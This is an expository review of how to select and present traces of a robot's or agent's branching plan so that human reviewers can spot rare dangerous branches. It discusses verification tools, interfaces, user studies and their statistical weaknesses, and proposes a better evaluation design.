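A program can often find dangerous branches without examining every trace, because it can check states instead. Schmalz and Jain describe a task with d layers that has 2d + 2 states but 2ᵈ paths. With 30 layers, it has 62 states and more than a billion paths. To check whether a finished plan is safe, a program visits each of its reachable states once and looks for a fail state. If it finds one, the path that led there is a trace to show the reviewer. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists eight works that summarise a policy by its *critical states*, those with a large effect on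 how the agent behaves. One of these works uses a formal check to find a critical state that is a counterexample to a requirement the agent was supposed to meet.

When a plan turns out to be unsafe, the next step is to find out whether a safe one exists. This is harder, because the program also has to consider actions that the plan doesn't use. Working backwards from the fail states takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, but Schmalz and Jain's test problems had so many fail states that the program ran out of memory. An earlier algorithm, TarjanSafe, works forwards and is usually fast, but in the layered task it follows every path.

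Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm, iPI, starts from an existing policy, tries to prove it safe and changes it only where it finds an unsafe state. Its running time is at most proportional to b × m × n, for n states, m actions and at most b outcomes per action. It settled almost all the test cases within a second, including some with 80 variables. On a version of the game Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly between obstacles, it was exponentially faster than TarjanSafe at confirming that states were safe.

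If the policy is a neural network, a program may be unable to visit every state. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann) extends a method that groups states together and calculates a set containing every state the policy can reach, and possibly others. If the set contains no fail state, the policy is safe. If it does, the policy may still be safe, so the program divides the groups more finely and tries again. The extension handles probabilities, so it can address how likely a failure is as well as whether one is possible. A summary, by contrast, includes only things that can happen but leaves some of them out.

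A reviewer doesn't need such a check if the plan is small enough to read, or if the harm is minor and reversible. The check is necessary when a single occurrence of the harm would be unacceptable and nobody can read every trace. Must-show rules need it too, because the program can't justify saying "no trace cuts the power" unless it has searched the whole plan. But the check can't rule out a fail state that nobody listed. For example, a check for power cuts won't reveal that the robot drives over a water pipe, though a reviewer watching T4 might notice it.

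### Keeping the ordinary journeys in view

A summary that shows only alarming traces misleads people about what the agent usually does.

In the Pac-Man study, some participants judged an agent by a single event, such as being caught by a ghost. The most misleading summaries showed the first few clips of play rather than selected dramatic moments. People who saw these first clips did particularly badly at comparing the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir think this was because the strongest agent took more risks early in the game. They conclude that a summary should convey how likely each situation is, so that viewers don't give an event too much or too little weight.

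For the robot, three traces and three percentages are enough. If there is a rock on the road one time in five and the cable is live one time in ten, the robot takes the road on 80% of its journeys (T1), takes the detour and leaves the power on in 18% (T4), and cuts the power in 2% (T5). If nobody can estimate the probabilities, the summary can still state that T5 happens only when there is a rock on the road and the cable is live, and that the program included it because of the power cut. The site manager may well know how often those two conditions occur together.

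## Presenting the chosen traces to the reviewer

T1, T4 and T5 are short strings of action names. The site manager has to see them as journeys the robot might make, and understand how they fit together and what they leave out. Porteous and colleagues built an interface for shipyard staff that combines a picture of the whole plan with animations of a few traces. Other researchers describe a plan in sentences, milestones or a condensed graph instead of showing traces.

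### The shipbuilding interface

The reviewer can see the complete plan as a radial tree with the start in the centre. Each node is an action or an observation, and the edges leaving an observation are labelled "true" and "false". Traces with more steps end further from the centre, so unusually long ones are easy to spot. Actions that achieve part of the goal have a bold border. Node labels are short, and a fuller description appears when the reviewer points at a node. The program draws a coloured line along each chosen trace.

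This picture shows how many traces there are and how complicated they are. Porteous and colleagues don't expect anyone to learn the traces from it, and there is rarely room to show more. On a ring with a radius of 10 centimetres, for example, the end points of 1,024 traces would be 0.6 millimetres apart.

The picture can also make important differences hard to see. T3, T4 and T5 each have seven nodes, counting both actions and observations, so all three end at the same distance from the centre. But with the same action times as before, T3 takes 90 minutes, T4 takes 75, and T5 leaves the site without power. The bold border would go to b, but k would look like any other step because it achieves no part of the goal. A must-show rule should therefore also highlight the dangerous action in the tree.

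The reviewer watches a 3D simulation of the trace. Two synchronised views show the robot from above and at an angle. Below them, a timeline has an icon for each action, which is grey before the action, yellow during it and green afterwards. In *An Interface for Communicating Branching Plans for Human-Agent Decision Making*, Porteous, Lindsay and Charles describe a 2021 version in which users can zoom in on the tree, pick a branch, and pause or rewind the animation. They also made a version for virtual reality headsets.

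The same screen can show a simulation or the robot's real work, and confusing the two could be dangerous, so simulated actions appear as a turquoise wireframe and real ones in solid grey. The animations are otherwise the same. Observations have their own animation, in which the robot checks the next square, finds rubble and then clears it. Without this animation, a viewer would see the robot clearing rubble and might not realise that it could have found none.

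### Starting from the optimistic plan

Porteous and colleagues organize the presentation around the optimistic plan because the planner built the rest of the tree from it. The robot might also follow one of the medoids, but Porteous and colleagues warn that a medoid may lack the "rationality and focus" of the optimistic plan.

If the site manager sees T1 first, the other traces are easier to learn as departures from it. T5 then adds only two facts: the robot takes the detour if there is a rock, and it cuts the power if the cable on the detour is also live. Someone who reads T5 on its own has to take in five actions and work out why the robot isn't on the road.

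Reviewers may take the first trace they see as a forecast, so the summary should include how often each trace occurs, or at least a warning that the frequencies are unknown.

### Before the start or along the way

A program can show all the chosen traces before the robot sets off, which Porteous and colleagues call *upfront* presentation. In *interleaved* presentation, it shows a few at the start and a few more at each *breakpoint*, a moment when an observation contradicts the optimistic plan. The robot then has a new optimistic plan, and the program chooses new traces from the futures still possible.

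Fewer traces remain to be shown at each breakpoint. The robot's plan has six traces at the start, three once the robot has found a rock, and one once it has found a live cable. If rocks block the road one time in five, the site manager never has to think about the detour on the other 80% of journeys. If every trace is shown at the start, the manager has to remember each one until it becomes relevant, and most never will. In a small trial by Porteous and colleagues, people who saw all the traces beforehand felt better informed, but people who saw them at the breakpoints more often knew what the robot would do next.

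Interleaving suits work slow enough for the reviewer to look at new traces before anything important happens. Upfront presentation suits high-risk work, especially if nobody can stop the agent once it has started. It is also the only option if the reviewer will be out of contact, as with a lunar rover when Earth is below the horizon.

The robot's plan shows how interleaving can go wrong. Suppose the program uses k-medoids to choose two traces each time. The site manager sees T1 and T4 at the start. When the robot finds a rock, T4, T5 and T6 remain, and every pair has the same total distance, so the program may leave out T5 again. T5 is certain to appear only when the robot has found the live cable and no other trace is possible. The site manager can still prevent the power cut then, but only if the robot waits for approval instead of carrying on while the animation plays.

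The reviewer is even more likely to miss an action on the optimistic plan, because no breakpoint comes before it. If the planner had assumed a live cable, the robot would cut the power without pausing. The obvious remedy is to combine the two designs and show the optimistic plan and every must-show trace before the start, then ordinary variations at the breakpoints.

### What each trace needs beside it

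An animation of T5 shows the robot cutting the power, but not how likely that is or how to avoid it. Each trace needs a few lines of text with:

- the observations that lead to it, including every alternative set if different observations lead to the same actions;
- the point where it leaves the optimistic plan or another trace on the page;
- the number of traces it stands for, and how those differ from it;
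- the reason for including it, if a must-show rule put it there.

The page as a whole needs the total number of traces and a note of what is missing. For the robot, it might look like this:

```
PLAN: DRIVE TO THE SITE AND BUILD

This page shows 3 of the plan's 6 possible journeys. A program searched all 6 for a loss of power and found one, in T5. It did not search for any other kind of harm.

The robot starts with course T1. If there is no rock or rubble on the road, it drives along the road and builds (70 minutes). T1 also stands for T2 and T3, in which the robot also clears rubble from the road (90 minutes). Together, the three traces account for 80% of journeys.

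Trace T4 shows what the robot does if there is a rock on the road, the cable is dead and there is no rubble on the detour. The robot takes the detour and builds, and the whole trace lasts 75 minutes. T4 splits from T1 before the robot sets off. It also represents T6, which lasts 95 minutes because the robot has to clear rubble from the detour. Together, T4 and T6 cover 18% of journeys.

T5 shows what the robot does when there is rock on the road and the cable on the detour is also live. The robot cuts the power to the site, which it cannot turn back on, then finishes the detour and builds. The trace takes 77 minutes and occurs on 2% of journeys. It splits from T4 after the first stretch of the detour. T5 represents no other trace and is included because of the power cut.

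NOT SHOWN: T2, T3 and T6. Each is the same as T1 or T4, except that
the robot clears rubble once.

The percentages assume a rock 1 time in 5 and, independently, a live
cable 1 time in 10. The plan assumes that the sensors are correct and
that clearing always works.
```

After reading this page, the site manager can have someone check the cable before the robot sets out, ask for a version of the plan in which the robot waits for permission, or accept a 2% chance of a power cut on a day when nobody needs the pumps.

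A program can easily produce the "stands for" lines by listing the actions that occur in some of a group's traces but not in the one on the page. These lines can also alert the reviewer to actions that no trace on the page contains. In a summary with only T1 and T4, T4 would stand for T5 and T6 as well, and its line would read "may also clear rubble or cut the power to the site". The site manager would then know to ask about the power cut. If a group has hundreds of traces, this list could be long, and the program would have to merge similar actions while keeping the dangerous ones separate.

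### Describing the plan in sentences

*PlanVerb*, by Canal, Krivić and colleagues, generates text like this automatically. Someone who knows the domain first tags each type of action with a verb, a subject and phrases such as "from the" and "to the". The program fills in the names of the objects and puts the verb in the right tense, so it can describe a plan before, during or after execution. It also merges repeated actions, so moves from A to B, B to C and C to D become one move from A to D through B and C. Users can restrict the text to one object or a range of steps, and choose how much detail and how many reasons it includes.

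The reasons come from the causal links between steps. In T5, cutting the power makes the cable safe to cross, so the program could write that the robot will cut the power to continue along the detour. This is much more helpful than "cut power", but it doesn't mention that the cable is live. A causal link records only what an action makes possible, so the program has to get the observation that made the action necessary from the tree. PlanVerb also describes one sequence at a time, so a contingent plan needs a separate text for each chosen trace.

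The settings can also hide the danger. At the most general level, with reasons switched off, the text includes only actions that achieve goals, so T5 becomes "the robot will build".

Canal and colleagues asked 42 people to read two descriptions of the same plan for a pair of office robots and answer questions about why certain actions were in it. One description listed every step without reasons, while the other merged steps and gave reasons. More than 80% answered correctly with reasons, compared with about half without them. Depending on the question, between 20% and 40% said they didn't know the answer when they had no reasons, compared with at most 2.4% when they did. This is good evidence that people can read the sentences and find the reasons in them, but it doesn't show that they could predict what a robot would do. The two texts also differed in length, not just in whether they gave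 reasons.

### Milestones that every execution passes

Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020), in *TLdR*, summarise a whole policy without choosing any traces. Their example is a digital assistant that plans a trip from home to a flight. The policy covers delays, traffic and other problems, and a traveller could hardly understand the complete graph. If the assistant gave one instruction at a time, the traveller couldn't judge whether the whole policy suited them. The summary therefore lists milestones in order: a station, the airport shuttle, the airport, the gate and the plane.

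A milestone, called a *policy landmark*, is a fact that is true at some point in every execution of the policy. To find landmarks, the program builds a simplified planning problem with one action for each state the policy can reach. That action requires the state and adds every fact that could become true next. Existing algorithms then find the facts that occur on every route to the goal. Some landmarks depend on the policy. For example, "in a taxi" is a landmark if the policy always uses a taxi, even if the traveller could have reached the airport by train.

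A landmark summary works well for a policy whose branches repeatedly pass through the same points. The robot's traces share almost nothing, so the only landmarks are reaching the site and finishing the building work. The power cut isn't a landmark because it happens in only one trace. By definition, a landmark summary leaves out everything that happens on some branches but not others, which is most of what a reviewer of a contingent plan needs to know.

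Users can also ask for the landmarks between two particular states to recover some detail. On the detour, one landmark would be that the robot knows the cable is dead. In T4 and T6 the robot finds the cable dead, while in T5 it cuts the power to make the cable dead. The landmark is accurate and sounds reassuring, but a reviewer wouldn't learn about the power cut from it. Landmarks could still make good headings for a summary, with the chosen traces underneath to show how the robot gets from one to the next. In user studies, Sreedharan and colleagues found that people tended to choose landmarks when they picked subgoals to summarise a policy.

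### Condensed graphs

A program can also keep the branches but draw fewer nodes. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes methods that merge many states into one by dropping unimportant features, and let the user ask for more detail where they want it.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) use small graphs to summarise teams of agents in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings, so the order of two agents' tasks is often unclear. The program takes each agent's sequence of completed tasks from one run and creates a node for each new task, labelled with the agents that did it. It draws an arrow from each task to the same agent's next one, then removes arrows that the others already imply. In the resulting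 *Hasse diagram*, two tasks with no path between them could have happened in either order. If the construction robot and a second robot split the tasks of cutting the power and radioing the crew, the site manager could see from the missing path between those tasks that the crew might lose power before the call.

For nine agents with seven search-and-rescue tasks, the diagrams have 8 nodes, compared with 534 for a baseline that draws a separate graph for each agent. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, they have 20 nodes, compared with 1,274. But each diagram covers a single run, while the baseline combines 100 runs. In the search-and-rescue case, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so showing every one would take 800 nodes, more than the baseline. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram, but when each occurs only once, someone still has to choose a few runs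 to show.

Twenty people used both kinds of summary to answer questions such as which robots could do a task and whether one task always came before another. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the new method and 3.1 with the baseline, which highlighted each agent's most likely sequence separately, even though those sequences might not occur together. The interface converted the three most frequent plans into a table of who does what and a list of ordering rules, with the likelihood of each plan, so participants didn't see the diagrams themselves. The result therefore supports showing a few complete joint plans in a simple layout.

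The same researchers also generate answers to questions, using "must" for conditions that always hold and "may" for those whose order is uncertain. In a second study, 21 people predicted the agents' behaviour better with these answers than with answers that left out the uncertain conditions. A summary of a contingent plan could use the same two words, for example "To cut the power, the robot must have found a rock and a live cable."

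### What people like and what helps them

It would be easy to choose between these forms by asking reviewers which they prefer, but people don't always prefer what helps them most. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested this with 231 people recruited online. They wrote out the policy of a simulated car on a three-lane motorway in four ways:

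- a decision tree, up to three questions deep;
- text that a program generated from the tree;
- a simplified and better laid-out version of that text;
- a program made of if-else statements.

All four explanations contained the same information, and each participant saw only one. Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, rating their confidence each time. Next, they received the explanation and repeated the task. At the end, they rated how useful, easy to use and trustworthy the explanation was.

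| | Tree | Simplified text | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | more than with either text | about 1.3 fewer out of 4 than with the tree | no significant difference from the tree reported |
| Gain in predictions, weighted by confidence | higher than simplified text | lowest of the three | higher than simplified text |
| Rated usefulness | lower than simplified text | highest of the three | lower than simplified text |
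| Rated ease of use | higher than the program | higher than the program | lowest |

People considered the text more useful, but it was less effective in helping them predict what the car would do. The form of the explanation had no measurable effect on trust. Text appealed less to people with more computing experience, and it did relatively better in the prediction task among people with less. Participants who had seen the car crash in the first video had a worse attitude to the explanation, but it helped them just as much as the others.

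The results support keeping the branches visible, at least when there are few of them. The tree in this experiment was small enough to read in full, so the results provide little evidence for using a radial tree with hundreds of nodes. It also described what the car does in each situation, whereas a contingent plan's tree follows one job from start to finish. No participant saw a selection of traces or had to approve anything. Still, the sample page would probably be better with a small tree beside the text, containing only the two questions that separate T1, T4 and T5. People who prefer text could still read it, and the tree would help them see what depends on what.

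### Letting the reviewer narrow the set

A reviewer can't answer every question from a fixed page. *Interactive Exploration of Plan Spaces* (Gnad, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) presents PlanPilot, a tool that lets users explore a large set of plans by requiring or excluding actions. Users choose from *facets*, which are actions that occur in some but not all of the remaining plans. The tool updates the facets after each choice and can count the remaining plans.

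In their small example, a worker handles aircraft parts and has three possible plans:

1. unload a wing, then unload a flap;
2. unload a wing, load an aileron, then load a wing;
3. unload a wing, load an aileron, then load a wing tip.

Every plan includes unloading the wing, so it isn't a facet. Excluding the wing tip leaves the first two plans, and requiring the flap leaves only the first.

PlanPilot was developed for a logistics problem at Airbus, where cargo planes deliver parts that staff store on racks until the factory needs them. A planner might ask why a part is on rack A instead of rack B. The tool keeps the plan up to that step, tries the alternative, and counts the plans that still work. If none do, the user can allow longer plans. To find out whether staff could take a rack out of service, the tool excludes, one at a time, the actions that use it. If at some point every remaining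 plan uses the rack, the staff can't do without it under the choices made so far. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) describes how such questions can often be answered without counting the plans, which matters when there are too many to list. Kornherr, Fichte and colleagues (2025) added a graphical interface in *Graphical Navigation in Solution Spaces using PlanPilot*.

The same idea works for the traces of a contingent plan, with both observations and actions as facets. Requiring "rock on the road" leaves T4, T5 and T6, and requiring k leaves T5. In a larger plan, many traces might contain k, and the observations they all share would be the conditions for a power cut. In the earlier plan with ten yes/no observations on every path, each choice of an answer halves the number of traces, so ten choices reduce 1,024 traces to one.

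The Airbus planner can avoid an action by excluding it and choosing any plan that remains, but the site manager can't choose which trace the robot will follow. Excluding k leaves five traces on the screen, but the robot will still cut the power if it finds a rock and a live cable. Preventing that requires searching for a new plan without k, which may not exist. An interface for contingent plans should therefore have separate buttons for hiding an action and for forbidding it.

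A reviewer who has never thought about the power supply won't ask about it, but the list of facets can prompt them to. Of the robot's ten actions, only b occurs in every trace, so the list would contain the other nine, including k. In a plan with hundreds of actions, k would be easy to overlook, so the must-show actions should come first.

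## Testing whether the summary lets people predict the agent

A summary works if its readers can predict what the agent will do, including in situations the summary left out. Readers are poor judges of whether they can do this, so evaluators have to ask them questions with right and wrong answers. Porteous and colleagues tested their shipbuilding interface this way.

### The shipbuilding study

They recruited 24 native English speakers for an online questionnaire and assigned them at random to three groups. Everyone followed one robot through one run of one branched plan, with four breakpoints. The groups differed in what they watched:

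- The baseline group watched an animation of the optimistic plan at the start, and of the new optimistic plan after each breakpoint.
- The upfront group also saw the tree diagram of the whole plan and ten traces picked by clustering, all before the robot set off.
- The interleaved group saw the tree diagram and two clustered traces at the start, then two more traces at each breakpoint.

Five pairs contain ten traces, so the last two groups saw about the same number. At each breakpoint, participants chose the robot's next action from a list. They also rated, from 0 to 5, how well informed they felt and how confident they were in their answer.

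| Breakpoint | Baseline: correct (confidence) | Upfront: correct (confidence) | Interleaved: correct (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% (2.1) | 66.7% (3.4) | 62.5% (2.8) |
| 2 | 60.0% (1.8) | 77.8% (3.9) | 62.5% (2.8) |
| 3 | 60.0% (2.5) | 33.3% (3.9) | 87.5% (2.3) |
| 4 | 80.0% (2.8) | 66.7% (3.9) | 87.5% (2.1) |
| **Average** | **62.5% (2.3)** | **61.1% (3.8)** | **75.0% (2.6)** |

The upfront group was by far the most confident but predicted no better than people who had seen only the optimistic plan. At the third breakpoint, two thirds of the group were wrong, and their confidence was as high as at any other point. The interleaved group became more accurate and less confident as the run went on.

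The other questions gave similar results. After the run, participants rated how well prepared they had been and tried to identify the robot's overall goal.

| | Baseline | Upfront | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt informed at the breakpoints (0–5) | 2.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Felt prepared, asked at the end (0–5) | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Confident about the goal (0–5) | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Identified the goal | 60.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |

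Porteous and colleagues expected the upfront group to start well and lose confidence as the run departed from the traces the group had seen. The group's accuracy rose, dropped sharply at the third breakpoint and then recovered, while its confidence rose after the first breakpoint and stayed up. Porteous and colleagues read these results as support for their expectation and describe accuracy as falling over the run, which fits the figures badly. They may still be right that the drop came from the run departing from the traces, because three observations had contradicted the planner's assumptions by the third breakpoint, so few of the ten traces can still have applied.

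### How much the numbers can bear

The percentages don't fit 24 participants. The upfront group's 33.3%, 66.7% and 77.8% require nine people or a multiple of nine. The interleaved group's 62.5% and 87.5% require eight, and the baseline's figures require ten, which makes at least 27 people in total. The end-of-run ratings fit the same group sizes (for example, the upfront group's 3.89 is 35 points divided among nine people), so the stated total is probably wrong.

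The baseline group of ten people gave 25 correct answers out of 40, the upfront group of nine gave 22 out of 36, and the interleaved group of eight gave 24 out of 32. On the final question, six people in each group identified the goal, so the differences in the last row of the table come entirely from the group sizes.

Porteous and colleagues report no significance tests. For the 12.5-point gap between the interleaved group and the baseline, the standard error is

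√(0.75 × 0.25 / 32 + 0.625 × 0.375 / 40) ≈ 0.108,

which gives a 95% interval from about −9 to +34 points. The interleaved traces may have helped a great deal, or done slight harm.

Even that interval is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 72 answers were independent. Each person gave four, and someone who understands the plan at one breakpoint will probably understand it at the next. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ, then m answers from that person carry as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If we assume ρ = 0.3, a typical value, four answers carry about as much information as two independent ones, and the interval widens to between −17 and +42 points. If the true gap were 12.5 points, a study of this size would have only about a 13% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

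The upfront group's accuracy was 1.4 points below the baseline's, but this estimate is also uncertain. Even if the answers are independent, the interval for the difference runs from −23 to +20 points, so the study doesn't show that ten traces are useless.

The difference in confidence, 1.5 points on a five-point range, is more likely to be real. The paper doesn't report how much individuals varied, but if their average ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, the gap would be 2.7 standard errors. The safest conclusion is that watching ten traces in advance makes people feel they know the plan, but it is still unclear whether they do.

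Two features of the design would limit the conclusions even with hundreds of participants. The baseline group never saw the tree diagram, so if other groups did better, the tree, the traces or both could be the reason. Apart from the optimistic plans, every trace participants saw came from the clustering program, with no randomly chosen traces for comparison. The study therefore compares ways of displaying a selection and can't show whether k-medoids selects well. Two traces picked at random from the futures still possible might have worked just as well.

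Septon and colleagues included randomly drawn summaries as a control in their study of HIGHLIGHTS. HIGHLIGHTS helped people more than the random summaries in Pac-Man, but not in the driving simulation. They prepared ten random summaries for driving and five for Pac-Man so that one lucky or unlucky draw wouldn't decide the result. A planner's designer therefore can't assume that a clever selection will help people more than a random one.

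### Feeling informed and being right

Septon and colleagues also found that how people rate an explanation can differ from how much they learn from it. They gave some participants bar charts of the rewards the agent expected. The charts made people clearly better at working out the agent's priorities in both games, but didn't substantially raise their confidence or satisfaction.

*From Actions to Words* (2025) compared video clips with text that a language model had written about the agent's behaviour. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent. They then had to match a summary to the right agent, choosing from three short videos. The text group did not do significantly better or worse than the video group on any of the three questions, but it was significantly more confident on one of them, about a short-sighted agent. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues gave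 the general warning in the title of a 2020 paper, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*.

Showing people more doesn't always make them more confident, either. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people were least confident in their answers after seeing the summary that combined every kind of highlight. According to the paper, viewers also extrapolate from the highlights to behaviour they haven't seen, so they may misjudge the agent.

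### Predicting what the summary leaves out

Anyone who reads three traces out of a thousand has to extrapolate to the rest, so a test should measure how well people do this. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, asked people to predict an agent's actions only in situations that weren't in the summary they had seen.

They started from two accounts of how a reader might predict behavior the summary doesn't show. A reader who *imitates* finds the most similar situation in the summary and assumes the agent will act the same way. A reader who *infers a goal* works out what the agent is trying to achieve, then asks what would achieve it. Suppose a site manager has seen T1 and T4 and has to guess what the robot does about a live cable. A manager who imitates would predict that it drives on, as it does in T4. One who infers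 a goal would predict that it does whatever gets it to the site, which might include cutting the power.

For each account, a program can choose the examples that would teach that kind of reader the most. Lage and colleagues tested both kinds of summary with 147 people in two settings. In one, a simulated doctor chose between two HIV drugs based on six blood measurements. In the other, an agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles. Each person saw one summary for one setting (12 examples for the doctor, 24 for the grid), practised on three predictions and then made nine more.

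| | Summary for imitators | Summary for goal-inferrers | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% correct | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV setting, the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). When participants described how they had made their predictions, 78% described something like imitation and only one person described inferring a goal, so the better summary was the one that suited how people were thinking. In the grid, the difference was not significant. 27% of participants described inferring a goal, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The 20 people who clearly inferred a goal got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for the 11 who imitated. But people chose their own way of reasoning, so those who inferred a goal may have understood the task better.

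A matching simulated reader answered 67% to 100% of the same questions correctly. The examples contained enough information, but people couldn't extract it. Someone who tests a summary only on a simulated reader will therefore badly overestimate how well it helps people predict the agent.

The lesson about imitation is the more useful one for a contingent plan. Reviewers of an unfamiliar plan will probably look for the nearest trace they have seen, which favors a small covering radius. They are then likely to go wrong at branches where one observation turns an ordinary journey into a dangerous one, as with T4 and T5, which are a single edit apart.

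Like the shipbuilding study, this one had no group that saw randomly chosen examples. Lage and colleagues tested random summaries only on simulated readers. They also had no group without a summary, so comparing participants with random guessing may overstate how much the summaries helped, because people may beat chance with common sense alone.

### Whether example plans are worth showing at all

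A reviewer might not need traces if the summary explained the plan's constraints instead. Schmalz, Groß and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations* (2026), but on a different planning problem, in which the user has more goals than any plan can achieve.

In one of their tasks, a parent has an afternoon for shopping, football training, a music lesson and driving relatives about. The user ticks the goals that the plan must achieve, and a planner looks for a plan. The software can also explain conflicts by listing *minimal unsolvable goal subsets*, or MUGS. Each is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier study by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, had 40 users for each task and gave half of them access to such explanations. The explanations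 tended to lead users to better combinations of goals.

Schmalz and colleagues asked whether the example plans still helped once users had the explanations. They gave 30 people the original tool, 30 a version that drew the conflicts as a chart, and 30 a version that explained conflicts without computing any plans. Everyone spent up to 20 minutes on each of three tasks (package deliveries, the parent's afternoon and a Mars rover's schedule) and earned a bonus based on the value of the goals they combined.

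The three groups performed about equally well, except that on one task the group using the original tool did significantly better than the group using the version without plans. The paper is inconsistent about which task it was. In one passage it is the parent's afternoon, from the twelfth minute onwards, with p-values of 0.022 and 0.025 from two different tests at that point. In two others it is the deliveries. Either way, the result is weak because comparing two new versions with the original on three tasks makes six comparisons, which gives roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one will look significant even if the versions make no difference.

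The study's results don't justify the researchers' conclusion that example plans offer no advantage to people who have the explanations. With just under 30 people per group after exclusions, a difference had to be at least about three quarters of a standard deviation for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Finding a plan also took 25 seconds on average and up to five minutes, while the version without plans answered within a few seconds. The longer wait may have offset a benefit from the plans.

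More importantly for someone reviewing a plan, users saw only which goals an example plan achieved, not its steps. The study therefore doesn't show whether watching T5 adds anything to the sentence "the robot cuts the power if it finds a rock and a live cable". The same method could test this by giving one group only the sentences and another group the sentences with the traces.

### Looking for a planted fault

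Unlike these studies, *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) asked people to find something wrong with an agent. Its simulated car drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen. From then on, it tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to work out what triggered the change. Eight used a search tool that found clips matching a description, such as "starts in lane 2, ends in lane 4". The other five could look through 40 clips that HIGHLIGHTS had selected.

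First, participants watched two videos of the fault and suggested possible triggers. Four of the five in the HIGHLIGHTS group included the right one, compared with two of the eight who had the search tool. After checking with their tools, one of the five gave exactly the right answer, compared with four of the eight. Three people in the HIGHLIGHTS group had replaced the correct trigger with a vaguer one.

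They watched 47 clips each on average, compared with 30 for the other group, but they lacked a way to find the cases that would distinguish one explanation from another, such as the car in lane 2 without another car below it. They also complained that clips often began close to a crash and left out what caused it. In the robot's plan, T4 is the case that distinguishes between explanations of T5, because the robot takes the detour in both.

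Thirteen people are too few for a firm comparison of the tools. Unlike someone approving a plan, the participants also knew that there was a fault, and the researchers told them what it was before the second task.

### A test of the selection method

These studies contain all the pieces of a better test. The test should compare equal numbers of traces chosen by clustering, at random and by risk.

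1. **Prepare three plans** of similar size from the reviewers' own line of work, with about a hundred traces each. The six-trace plan is too small, because five traces would show nearly all of it.
2. **Set aside the question branches.** Before any method makes its choice, remove four harmless traces from each plan's pool. Ask about the step that follows each trace's last observation. In a tree, no other trace contains that step, so nobody will have seen the answer.
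3. **Choose the summaries.** Each has the optimistic plan and five more traces. The first method takes medoids. The second draws at random, with a new draw for every participant. The third applies must-show rules and fills the remaining places with typical traces. The tree diagram, captions and layout stay the same.
4. **Rotate the methods.** Every participant reviews all three plans, each with a different method, and each method appears equally often with each plan.
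5. **Plant a dangerous branch in the last plan only.** If it came earlier, people would search the later plans for another one. The first two plans, which are harmless, show how often reviewers raise false alarms.

If the planted branch contains an action on the must-show list, the risk method will always include it, so that method is guaranteed to win. The last plan should therefore have two versions, one with a harm on the list, such as the power cut, and one with a harm that nobody listed, such as driving over a water pipe.

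It is also worth piloting the questions on about twenty people who have seen only the optimistic plan. If nearly all of them know that a robot that finds rubble will clear it, that question can't distinguish good summaries from bad ones. Eifler and colleagues learned from trial runs that people give up on problems that are too hard, and that a progress bar showing the bonus earned so far keeps them working. Schmalz and colleagues required participants to pass a comprehension check and solve a small practice problem first. Real site managers would be the best participants, but they are scarce, so both teams paid members of the public.

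### What to measure

*Accuracy* is the share of correct predictions on the unseen branches.

*Calibration* is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. A rating from 0 to 5 can't measure this, because a rating of 3.8 doesn't correspond to a known accuracy. Participants should instead give the percentage chance that their answer is right. The *Brier score* is the average of (stated chance − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. If two people each get 60% of the questions right, the one who always states 60% scores 0.24 and the one who always states 90% scores 0.33. People should state these chances before they learn their results. In the study of robot teams by Boggess and colleagues, participants heard how accurate they had been before they rated the summaries, which may have influenced their ratings.

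The *detection rate* is the share of reviewers who refuse to approve the last plan and name the planted action as the reason. A finer score, like the one Amitai and colleagues used, would give extra points for naming the conditions that lead to it. Detection depends on the program as well as the reader:

P(detect) = P(shown) × P(noticed if shown) + P(not shown) × P(guessed if not shown)

A program can calculate P(shown), so the test needs participants only to estimate how often reviewers notice a harm they are shown and how often they guess one they aren't. If one trace in a hundred contains the harm and the summary has five random traces, P(shown) is about 5%. Even if 80% of reviewers notice the harm when they see it, only about 4% will detect it unless some of them guess.

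The test should measure reading time and answering time separately. A summary that raises accuracy by five points but doubles the reading time may not be worth using. Boggess and colleagues found that their new summaries improved accuracy while response times stayed about the same, which is a stronger result than a gain in accuracy alone.

### How many people it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

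n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers. For the shipbuilding study's gap, 62.5% against 75%, that is 212. Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people, but less than one might hope, because their answers are correlated. The table again assumes ρ = 0.3.

| Design | Difference to detect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, 4 questions each | 62.5% vs 75% correct | 101 per group |
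| Separate groups, 12 questions each | 62.5% vs 75% correct | 76 per group |
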